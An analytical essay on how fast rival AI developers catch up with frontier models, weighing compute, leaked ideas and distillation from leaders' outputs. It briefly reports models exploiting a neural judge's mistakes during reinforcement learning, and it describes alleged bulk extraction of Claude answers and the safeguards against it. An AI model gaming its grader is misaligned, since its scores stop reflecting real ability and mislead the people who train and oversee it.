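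But algorithmic progress includes published methods as well as secret know-how. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* names the switch to the Transformer as a huge gain. It also mentions a 2022 correction known as Chinchilla, in which DeepMind showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. The researchers published both findings. If most gains are public like these, Kaplan can be right about algorithms while the leader's secrets add almost nothing to a rival's lag.

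Efficiency also seems to improve faster for newer capabilities. *The Price of Progress* groups models by their scores on the science test GPQA Diamond. The price of running a model fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. If training costs follow the same pattern, rivals should need less time to match a recent capability than the average rate suggests.

The same paper also finds that GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held fixed. Part of a leader's advantage may therefore come from letting its model work longer on each question. Training compute doesn't measure this kind of scale, and a rival willing to pay for it can often copy it.

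### Two ways of dividing the same progress

Making the periods and compute figures comparable removes much of the disagreement. Some of the rest is about whether to credit scale or know-how when a method works only at large scale. Davidson guesses at how companies calculate their efficiency gains and illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so it reports a gain of about 3x. At the 2025 scale, the new methods might have given a gain of only 2.5x.

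A follower that can't afford the larger run gets the 2.5x, so the leader's figure makes catching up look easier than it is. The regression may err in the other direction by crediting compute with gains that depend on new methods. Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting β differ between periods. Their estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the rise was not statistically significant.

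If developing better algorithms takes compute, then compute is just as important when algorithms explain most progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a spillover from investment in compute. This fits Kaplan's statement well. Anthropic may keep each training run below 10²⁶ FLOP and still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

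### What each account predicts about catching up

If the size of the training run matters most, rivals should catch up in order of their compute. The record is mixed. Developers with little compute do trail the big closed ones, but compute did not decide who caught up first with o1-preview. Amazon's Ergo was also much further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Amazon is one of the largest cloud companies in the world. (Amazon may have cared more about making Ergo cheap.)

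If private methods matter most, even well-funded rivals should need months to match a real jump in capability. Anthropic's 5.4-month lag behind o1-preview fits that prediction, but OpenAI's lag of a few weeks behind Mythos Preview does not. If methods matter most but spread quickly, nearly all developers should catch up quickly, including those with few chips. The usual six-month lag for open-weight models fits this explanation best, provided the compute gap is as large as people think.

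Kaplan's disclosure casts doubt on that gap. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10²⁵ FLOP, so a Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have used ten times as much compute, but one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP only three times as much. If DeepSeek's compute doubles and its efficiency grows sixfold each year, a tenfold gap causes a lag of 11.1 months and a threefold gap a lag of only 5.3 months. With a threefold gap, a six-month lag would mean that the leader had a net advantage of about 1.2x beyond its extra compute, not that the rival had a net gain.

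So copying may look more successful than it is because analysts overestimate the compute used in the leaders' training runs. Until developers publish the compute used for particular models, an analyst should calculate the result for both a threefold and a tenfold compute gap, and draw no conclusion about secrets if the choice of gap changes which side has the advantage.

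## Allowing for ideas that leak, are published or are found twice

The copying gain D in the lag formula is what a rival gains by picking up the leader's ideas and by training on the leader's outputs. Ideas are harder to trace, because a rival can pick them up without using the leader's model. The rival may also have had the same idea already, in which case a fast match involves no copying.

### How know-how reaches a rival

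Papers leave the clearest trace, since they are dated and cite one another. They can shorten a lag greatly, because a rival can start work before the leader has finished. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traced its approach to "think step by step" prompting, which researchers had described in May 2022. Methods that anyone can read about belong in the shared growth in efficiency, a, and not in D.

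Researchers who change employers bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed, and this saves the new employer the time and computing power needed to repeat them. Career histories are often public, so an analyst can check whether anyone moved from the leader to the rival before the rival matched the capability. Some researchers have left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral, for example, but higher pay mostly draws people towards the big American developers. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Hiring therefore probably shortens lags among the big American developers more than it helps Chinese developers catch up.

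Informal talk leaves almost no trace. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers swap technical secrets with friends after work. Older industries work in much the same way. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American steel companies that melt scrap in small mills and found that ten routinely traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers in the American steel industry and found that 83% had given technical information to a colleague at another steel company in the previous year.

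Von Hippel found that the engineers refused requests for information that seemed vital to their own company, so talk probably spreads useful tricks faster than it spreads the secret a lead depends on. But engineers can misjudge what is vital. One mill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because only it could roll a certain shape. Then its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting.

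Suppliers also carried know-how between the steel mills, and companies that sell training data may do the same in AI. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats an off-the-record story from Beijing in which a leading developer pays about $10 million for a labelled dataset that the vendor may not resell for one or two months. Chinese developers then buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. Nobody has verified the story. If it is true, part of the lag comes from the vendor's resale restriction, not from how hard the capability was to develop.

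Outsiders can also work out a lot from a product and its developer's descriptions of it. When they publish their reconstructions, the analyst gets a date by which a clue was available. *Channels of R&D Spillovers*, a survey of 358 Swiss research executives, found that reverse engineering was among the most effective ways to learn about rivals' new products, though the executives rated doing their own research as more effective. This suggests that a company needs to be working on similar problems to make much use of a leak, so a rival with few chips to spare for experiments would gain less from it.

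Even the news that a capability is possible helps competitors, because their managers no longer have to fear that the whole effort will fail. A sign of this effect is a burst of similar projects soon after an announcement, from teams that had shown little interest before.

### AlphaFold 2: seven months from an outline

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins. It described five features of the design:

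- The network started from raw alignments of related protein sequences, not from statistics that another program had extracted from them.
- It used attention, a mechanism that can relate distant parts of a sequence.
- It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of the distances between its parts.
- It then adjusted the positions of the atoms directly in three dimensions.
- Training optimized the whole chain together, from the final shape back to the input sequence.

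According to Epoch AI, DeepMind did not reveal the exact architecture, the training methods or the loss functions (the formulas that measure the network's errors) until 15 July 2021.

On that same day, a team led from the University of Washington published a system called RoseTTAFold. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team tried many ways of passing information around the network, because DeepMind had not published its method. They first built a version with two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distance map, which did considerably better than their earlier system. They then added a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates, so that all three kinds of information could influence one another throughout. The third track was their own idea and gave their best results.

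RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest that hardware may have limited the size of their network, or that DeepMind may have used a better design or more compute for each prediction. DeepMind reported running several chips for days on a single protein, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip after finding related sequences. The difference in training compute was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2.

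DeepMind's ideas could still have been new despite the short lag. The Washington group had come second in the same contest, so it already had the expertise, and it had access to the public database of known protein structures. Yet it was well behind until DeepMind outlined its approach. Seven months later, it clearly beat its own contest entries on the same proteins. The group might have improved anyway, but the outline probably accounts for most of the improvement. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence of novelty than the lag.

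The seven months are a censored interval, because RoseTTAFold had not yet matched AlphaFold 2 when DeepMind published the full method. Nobody can know how long a match would have taken without that publication.

### Reasoning models: what DeepSeek still had to find

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1, disclosed the general approach, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to reason. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training tasks or how it scored answers.

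Outsiders soon filled in some of the gaps. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* looked for clues in the announcement's wording. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that o1 had learned to search through possible solutions as it wrote, rather than using a separate program to do so. A rival that accepted this could skip building a complicated search system.

DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm, because its researchers had published one called GRPO earlier in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how it works. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward r. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage:

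A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 point each, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with positive advantages. If all 16 answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard.

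DeepSeek still had to find a reward that worked at scale and a good starting point. It chose simple rules for the reward. A program checked whether a mathematical answer was correct or code passed its tests, and whether the model had laid out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge, because models learned to exploit the judge's mistakes during long training. It also skipped the usual first step of training the model on worked examples, because it believed human ways of reasoning might hold the model back.

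The result was an experimental model, R1-Zero, whose score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. To fix these problems, DeepSeek collected thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, though the reward slightly lowered performance. It then trained the model on a mixture of reasoning and other tasks, and ran another round of reinforcement learning to produce R1. That round used neural networks to score helpfulness and safety for only the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked the same exploitation.

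DeepSeek published this recipe along with R1's weights, so secrecy could no longer explain why a developer lacked a basic reasoning model. DeepSeek's own updated R1 caught up with o1-preview on a broad set of tests in May 2025, four months after the basic method became public. The last four months of that 8.5-month lag are therefore evidence about compute, data and practice, not about OpenAI's original idea.

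The ingredients of the idea were not new. Chain-of-thought prompting was two years old, and DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to teach its models mathematics. OpenAI seems to have added proof that a simple combination of the two kept improving with scale. That proof seems to have been very valuable, since the top ECI scores rose much faster afterwards. It was also easy to pass on, because it can be stated in one sentence. The short lag shows that the idea was easy to copy, and probably that DeepSeek was already close, but it doesn't show that the idea was unimportant.

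### When several teams are already close

Suppose one rival would need 24 months to find a method by itself, but only four with the leader's announcement to guide it. Another rival was going to finish in four months anyway. Both have a lag of four months, even though the capability was far ahead of what the first could do alone and the second had nearly reached it already. Leaks normally speed a rival up, so an observed lag is only a minimum for the time the rival would have needed unaided, and a long lag is more informative than a short one.

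To tell these cases apart, an analyst can look at what the rival was doing before the announcement. If several teams had published work on the same problem, as DeepSeek had with GRPO, a fast match suggests that others were already close to the idea on their own. A match that comes too soon for a new training run, like GPT-5.5's with Claude Mythos Preview, also suggests this, as does a solution that differs from the leader's.

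Near-simultaneous discoveries may be less independent than they look. The big American developers hire from the same pool of researchers, who read the same papers and hear the same gossip. Two developers can reach a result within weeks of each other because both heard the same rumour a year earlier.

### What imitation cost in older industries

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues published a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that imitating a product cost about 65% as much as inventing it, on average, and took about 70% as long. The ratio of imitation time to invention time varied widely, however. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that it was either below 0.40 or above 1.00 for about half the products.

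For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as invention, often because making related products had given the inventor specialised know-how that no patent disclosed.

Mansfield counted imitation time from the start of the imitator's research, whereas a lag is counted from the leader's announcement. Suppose a leader spent 12 months on a capability and a rival needs 70% as long, or 8.4 months. If the rival starts on the day of the announcement, its lag is 8.4 months. If it started five months earlier, its lag is only 3.4 months, although the work was just as hard. Mansfield's ratio, 70% in both cases, is therefore a better measure of difficulty, but AI companies rarely reveal when their projects began.

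In a 1985 study of 100 American companies, Mansfield found that the details of a new product or process generally leaked to rivals within about a year. Rivals learned of a decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months on average. Open-weight developers usually match a closed model in about six months, so either AI know-how leaks faster than industrial technology did or rivals often catch up without leaked information. The comparison is loose because most of Mansfield's imitators had to set up production, while an AI developer can run its new model on chips it already has.

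### Borrowing in both directions

Epoch AI doubts that ideas can make up for a shortage of chips, even if they spread this easily, because borrowing helps a follower close the gap only if it gains more than the leader does. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in effective compute is still tenfold. Leaders can also learn from followers by reading their papers, studying their open models and hiring their researchers. A follower that understood a new method at once would still have to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving.

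Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that when other companies in a field raise their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2–3%. Extrapolating to a tenfold increase, far beyond what the estimate was meant for, would give a gain of 1.6x to 2x. Market value differs from efficiency, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so this is at best weak evidence that spillovers are worth less than a tenfold advantage in compute.

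There is good evidence that ideas also flow from followers to leaders. DeepSeek developed both GRPO and MLA, a design that reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and any American developer can use them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are now building products on Chinese open models. Using a model's weights is not the same as adopting its training methods, but it does show that American developers borrow from Chinese ones too. Some of a leader's efficiency may therefore come from methods its rivals published, and an analyst should not count that part as the leader's secret.

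This two-way borrowing matters less for a single lag than for the race as a whole. Anything a leader borrows after reaching a capability can raise the next level that the rival has to match, but not the current one. So Epoch AI can be right that borrowing will not let followers overtake the leaders, even if it shortens every lag.

Followers also borrow from one another. Lambert writes that many Chinese developers deliberately build on their peers' innovations. AI Proem heard, again without confirmation, that Moonshot had based Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek V3 and that Z.ai had based GLM-5 on DeepSeek V3.2. Even if that is true, Kimi K2.5 involved further training on about 15 trillion tokens, so building it took far more than copying. A rival's gain that came from another follower's published work is not evidence of a leak from the leader.

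General capability depends on many small improvements and a lot of compute, so one leaked idea can't close much of a tenfold gap. Epoch AI allows for an exception when a breakthrough is as large as reasoning training. If a new capability depends mainly on a single idea, a rival that learns the idea may need only enough compute to apply it, so a very novel capability can still have a short lag.

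## Allowing for rivals that train on the leader's outputs

A rival that trains on the leader's outputs can copy a capability without finding out how the leader produced it. The rival can then skip the work of getting the method to succeed, which it would still have to do if it had learned only the leader's idea. A capability can therefore spread quickly while the method behind it stays secret.

### How distillation works

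Distillation takes four steps:

1. The rival writes or collects prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as thousands of programming problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It throws out the bad answers. A program can run code or check a mathematical result, and another model can grade the rest.
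4. It fine-tunes its own model, called the student, on the answers that remain. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been through pretraining.

During fine-tuning, a program adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's answers more likely, one token at a time. The quantity it reduces is

loss = −Σ ln p(xₜ)

Here p(xₜ) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's t-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token assigned 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and one assigned 80% adds 0.2.

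Epoch AI points out that this is a loose use of the word "distillation". In the original sense, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one token 60%, another 30% and a third 10%, the student learns from all three figures. An outsider usually sees only the token the teacher produced, so a rival probably learns less from each example than a developer that distils its own model.

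The teacher can also help without supplying answers to copy, by writing practice tasks or by grading the student's attempts, with the grades used as rewards for reinforcement learning. scaling01 thinks using a stronger model as a judge already counts as distillation.

Suppose a leader spends a year finding a training method that raises its success rate on long programming tasks from 20% to 70%. A rival fine-tunes on 100,000 of the leader's solutions and reaches 60% three months after the leader's release. The rival still doesn't know the method and can't use it to go from 70% to 90%. Yet the lag alone would suggest that the method was easy to reproduce, because a large copying gain has offset a large secret in the lag formula.

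A rival that has only copied the leader should level off near the leader's ability until the leader releases something better, while one that has learned the method should keep improving even if the leader releases nothing. This test is hard to apply because most developers probably copy and do their own research at the same time.

### How much compute it saves

The clearest figures come from DeepSeek, which used its own R1 as the teacher for several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. It trained them on 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. The table shows the scores Epoch AI reports for R1 and four students on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA).

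| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on the harder AIME. Its GPQA score is worse than it looks, because each question has four options and guessing would give 25%. On GPQA, the largest student kept 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept 19%. An analyst who tested only MATH would conclude that the smallest student had nearly caught up.

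The fine-tuning itself took very little compute. One pass over 4 billion tokens takes the largest student about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is some 5,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1. But the student's figure leaves out the pretraining of the Qwen model, which Alibaba had already done, so distillation did not cut the compute needed to build a reasoning model from scratch by a factor of 5,000. The scores also don't show how much the students gained, because the Qwen models could already solve some of these problems.

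Epoch AI tried to allow for pretraining by asking how much of it the distilled models saved. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. Epoch AI finds such a wide difference suspicious, and so looked for cases where a model kept its abilities across many subjects:

- Olmo 3, an open model from the American institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. At a fixed size, that means about a sixth of the compute. However, distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved.
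- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks. OpenAI also has full access to its own teachers, unlike a rival.

From this, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed by several times and narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. It calls the evidence patchy. None of these cases provides the measurement the estimate needs, which would require a developer to train two otherwise identical models, one with a rival's outputs and one without, and test both on unfamiliar tasks.

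If a rival's compute doubles and its efficiency grows sixfold each year, a threefold compute saving from distillation shortens its lag by about 5.3 months, and a sixfold saving by about 8.7 months. Distillation alone could therefore explain the open-weight developers' surprising speed, but these figures are too rough to show that it is a better explanation than an overestimate of the leaders' compute.

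### What a student has to learn for itself

Copying works less well for long tasks, where a model has to act, see what happens and correct itself. The teacher's saved solutions consist mostly of good steps, so they give the student few examples of how to recover when it eventually makes a mistake the teacher would not have made. A student that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from errors would complete a 32-step task 52% of the time, but a 100-step task only 13% of the time.

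Reinforcement learning lets the student model practise on its own attempts, including the failed ones. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that open developers' constant distillation of the best closed models probably explained much of their catching up. He also thought distillation was becoming less relevant, because post-training now depends more on a model's own experience than on having the smartest teacher. A rival therefore needs its own practice tasks, the software to run them and enough chips for a great many attempts.

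Moonshot seems to have followed this path. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after Kimi K3 and was built on the same base. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot gave the model substantially more reinforcement learning compute, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't rule out help from American models, which Moonshot could have used to write tasks or grade answers.

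Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. Franzen reports that in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports that Kimi scored 16.7% and GPT-6 Astra 31.1% on 60 programming tasks that test judgement about unfamiliar systems. Distilling the skills tested by the index could produce this pattern, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1% on the same tasks, so a low score on them is not a sign of distillation. Surge AI sells training data, so it has an interest in showing that models need more of it.

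### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models, in violation of its terms of service. The counts for the three companies come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic made the same accusation against operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory in a letter to two American senators on 10 June. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic said in the letter that this activity took place between 22 April and 5 June.

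The table converts the alleged exchanges into tokens, using Lambert's suggestion of around 10,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Skills allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agents, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
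| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 130 billion | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba-linked operators | More than 28.8 million | 288 billion | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

If these figures are right, MiniMax had over 30 times as much text from Claude as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen. DeepSeek had less than half as much text from Claude as it used for that distillation, so it is hard to attribute its general progress to copied Claude answers. DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader might have mattered more, because each grade can guide the training of a model that writes its own answers.

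Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical data about the requests, sometimes with confirmation from industry partners. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. This suggests a rival can start copying almost as soon as it has access, so it makes sense to measure a lag that involves distillation from the public release.

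According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation that February, telling a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

None of the first three companies accused had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, which had seen the June letter. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where improper copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a common and legitimate method when developers use it on their own models. Authorised copying would shorten the catch-up lag just as much as unauthorised copying.

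*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection against distillation, cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts. The counts also measure how much text the companies allegedly collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic claims that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and uses this claim to defend export controls on chips. Anthropic has a reason to emphasise copying, because rivals' success would otherwise suggest that the controls were failing.

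Outsiders have tried to detect copying from the models' outputs. One method compares the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often. Epoch AI says the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but it is unsure how much weight to give them, since it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. A model can also pick up another's style from AI-written text on the web.

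scaling01 looked at the speed of progress instead. From around August to October 2025, Chinese developers improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation on a large scale might explain that, but so might training aimed at the skills in the index, or the general advantage of following a path that others have found. scaling01 also picked the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, which exaggerates the effect, and admits that this is not a particularly good way to date the start of copying.

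### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the alleged distillation a heist of American intellectual property. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) covers the accusations and the response to them.

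Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that the dates made the accusation absurd. Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model in 15 days.

Xian left out an earlier release. Anthropic first made Fable 5 public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), 37 days before Moonshot's announcement. The model became unavailable on 12 June, going by the dates in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and returned on 1 July. So the public had access for about 18 of the 37 days.

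Moonshot can't have built Kimi K3 from scratch on Fable 5's outputs, because even 37 days is too short for a new training run. But distillation can come at the end of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which shares Kimi K3's base, uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). One training pass over 4 billion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 30% of their top speed could do in less than three hours. Collecting and filtering the outputs and testing the model would take much longer, but not obviously more than 37 days.

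Anthropic said at the launch that when its software flagged a request to Fable 5 as a distillation attempt, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. If this safeguard worked well, a rival trying to copy Fable 5 would have received many answers from a weaker model.

The dates don't rule out the broader accusation, which covered other American models too. Anthropic had alleged five months earlier that Moonshot was collecting Claude's answers. Moonshot could therefore have trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of older Claude models without using Fable 5.

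Other researchers objected that the officials had given no evidence. Some called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that copyright does not protect a model's outputs. That legal argument has no bearing on how Moonshot caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Kimi K3 "pretty good" but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Brockman had a commercial reason to endorse the accusation, so his caution deserves some weight.

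Researchers also pointed to Moonshot's own technical work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses two of the company's designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Training on another model's outputs doesn't reveal that model's internal design, so Moonshot did not get these designs by distillation. They show that Moonshot has skilled engineers, but not how much the designs contributed to Kimi K3's ability.

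mtslive, in *America First*, is sure that Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models, but admits that the evidence is mostly a few interesting tweets. The article proposes measuring what share of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. Nobody has published such a measurement for Kimi K3.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, Moonshot had more compute than outsiders assumed, and copying need not explain as much of its short lag. scaling01 offers a third explanation, that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up because American developers were holding back their best models.

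Moonshot probably used some American outputs at some stage, since Anthropic's allegation is specific and the practice is common. The claim about Fable 5 may be true but is unproven. An analyst should treat Kimi K3's lag as shortened by an unknown amount.

### What happened when the leader withheld its outputs

Claude Mythos Preview offers a way round this problem. Because of the model's large jump in capability, Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. Rivals could read about the model from 7 April 2026, but they could not easily collect millions of its answers. If they rely on distillation to catch up, they should have taken longer than usual to match it.

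The experiment lasted 63 days, from the release of Mythos Preview until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Anthropic described Fable 5's underlying model as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so rivals could again collect answers at about that level, apart from the 19-day interruption. The exceptions were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, where Fable 5's safeguards passed most requests to Opus 4.8.

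All the activity that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba-linked operators took place within those 63 days. Unless the operators got answers through one of the selected partners, they were copying weaker Claude models. Anthropic nevertheless told the senators that distillation was helping China approach Mythos Preview's capabilities. That could be true if training on older models' outputs builds useful skills, but such training would not copy Mythos Preview itself.

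Whether anyone has matched Mythos Preview depends on the rival and the test:

| Rival | Evidence | Time since Mythos Preview's announcement | Time since Fable 5's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | About level on the ECI | 16 days | Came out first |
| Kimi K3, 16 July | Below on the ECI | More than 100 days | More than 37 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October | Level with the newer Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index | At most 199 days | At most 136 days |
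| Ergo, 1 December | Level with Fable 5 on the Progress Index | 238 days | 175 days |

The ECI comparisons use scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. Epoch has raised Fable 5's score from 160 to 162.5 since scaling01's article, so Mythos Preview might also score slightly higher on the newer scale. Even then, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro would be within the margin of error. For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5. SCSP later reported 158 for Kimi K3 and 163 for Fable 5.

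The Progress Index covers only publicly available models, so Kimi K3.1 Pro can be compared with Mythos Preview only indirectly. The comparison requires assuming that a model level with Fable 5.1 has passed Fable 5, and that Fable 5 is a fair substitute for Mythos Preview. On those assumptions, the first Chinese match came no later than 23 October, about six and a half months after Mythos Preview, or on 4 November if the match is dated from when Moonshot published the weights.

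Scores on the separate Intelligence Index seem to contradict this. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55, while Fable 5 scored 60 in June. But EconoTimes gives Kimi K3.1 Pro only 46 to 47 on the same index, so scores evidently depend on the version or settings. Comparing a June score with an October one could therefore produce a false match or hide a real one.

The lag was longer for the cyber skills that made Mythos Preview famous, and it may be impossible to finish measuring. In July, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models, so the lag had already passed 100 days. Moonshot then deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. If testers find K3.1 Pro falls short of Mythos Preview, they won't know whether Moonshot couldn't match the capability or chose not to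 release it.

### Why the experiment is hard to interpret

The restricted release did not produce an unusual lag on the Progress Index, since six and a half months is well within the ordinary range of three to nine months for open-weight models. This is weak evidence against the strongest claim about distillation, that Chinese developers can't advance without copying the newest American model. It is weak because Moonshot could have collected Fable 5's answers for most of the time between June and October.

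Counting from Fable 5's release instead gives four and a half months, which is also typical. The lag should be typical when counted from public access if copying is essential, or from the announcement if copying doesn't matter. The two counts differ by only two months, and past lags vary by more than that. Judging by the completed open-weight intervals since o1-preview, an analyst would need roughly ten restricted releases like this one to have a good chance of seeing a two-month effect.

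A developer with full access to Mythos's answers might still have lacked the compute to train a model large enough to learn from them. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, about 3.6 times as many as Kimi K3. If compute differed by the same factor, the earlier calculation for pairs of models would give Moonshot a net copying gain of only 1.3x, compared with about 5x for three of the five pairs there. A gain that small would be expected if restricting access had worked, but the estimate depends on a rumour, and parameter counts are a poor substitute for training compute.

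The size of Mythos Preview may not have been essential either. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for less than half the price, and scaling01 thinks it was probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, a developer with full access to the larger model could reproduce most of its capability in a smaller one within two months. Rivals lacked that access, so size and secrecy may have reinforced each other as barriers to catching up.

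OpenAI's quick match helps separate these explanations. OpenAI had no general access to Mythos Preview's answers either, yet GPT-5.5 Pro matched that model after 16 days. So a developer with plenty of chips and its own advanced methods did not need the answers. Distillation seems to partly substitute for those advantages, and it matters most for developers that lack them.

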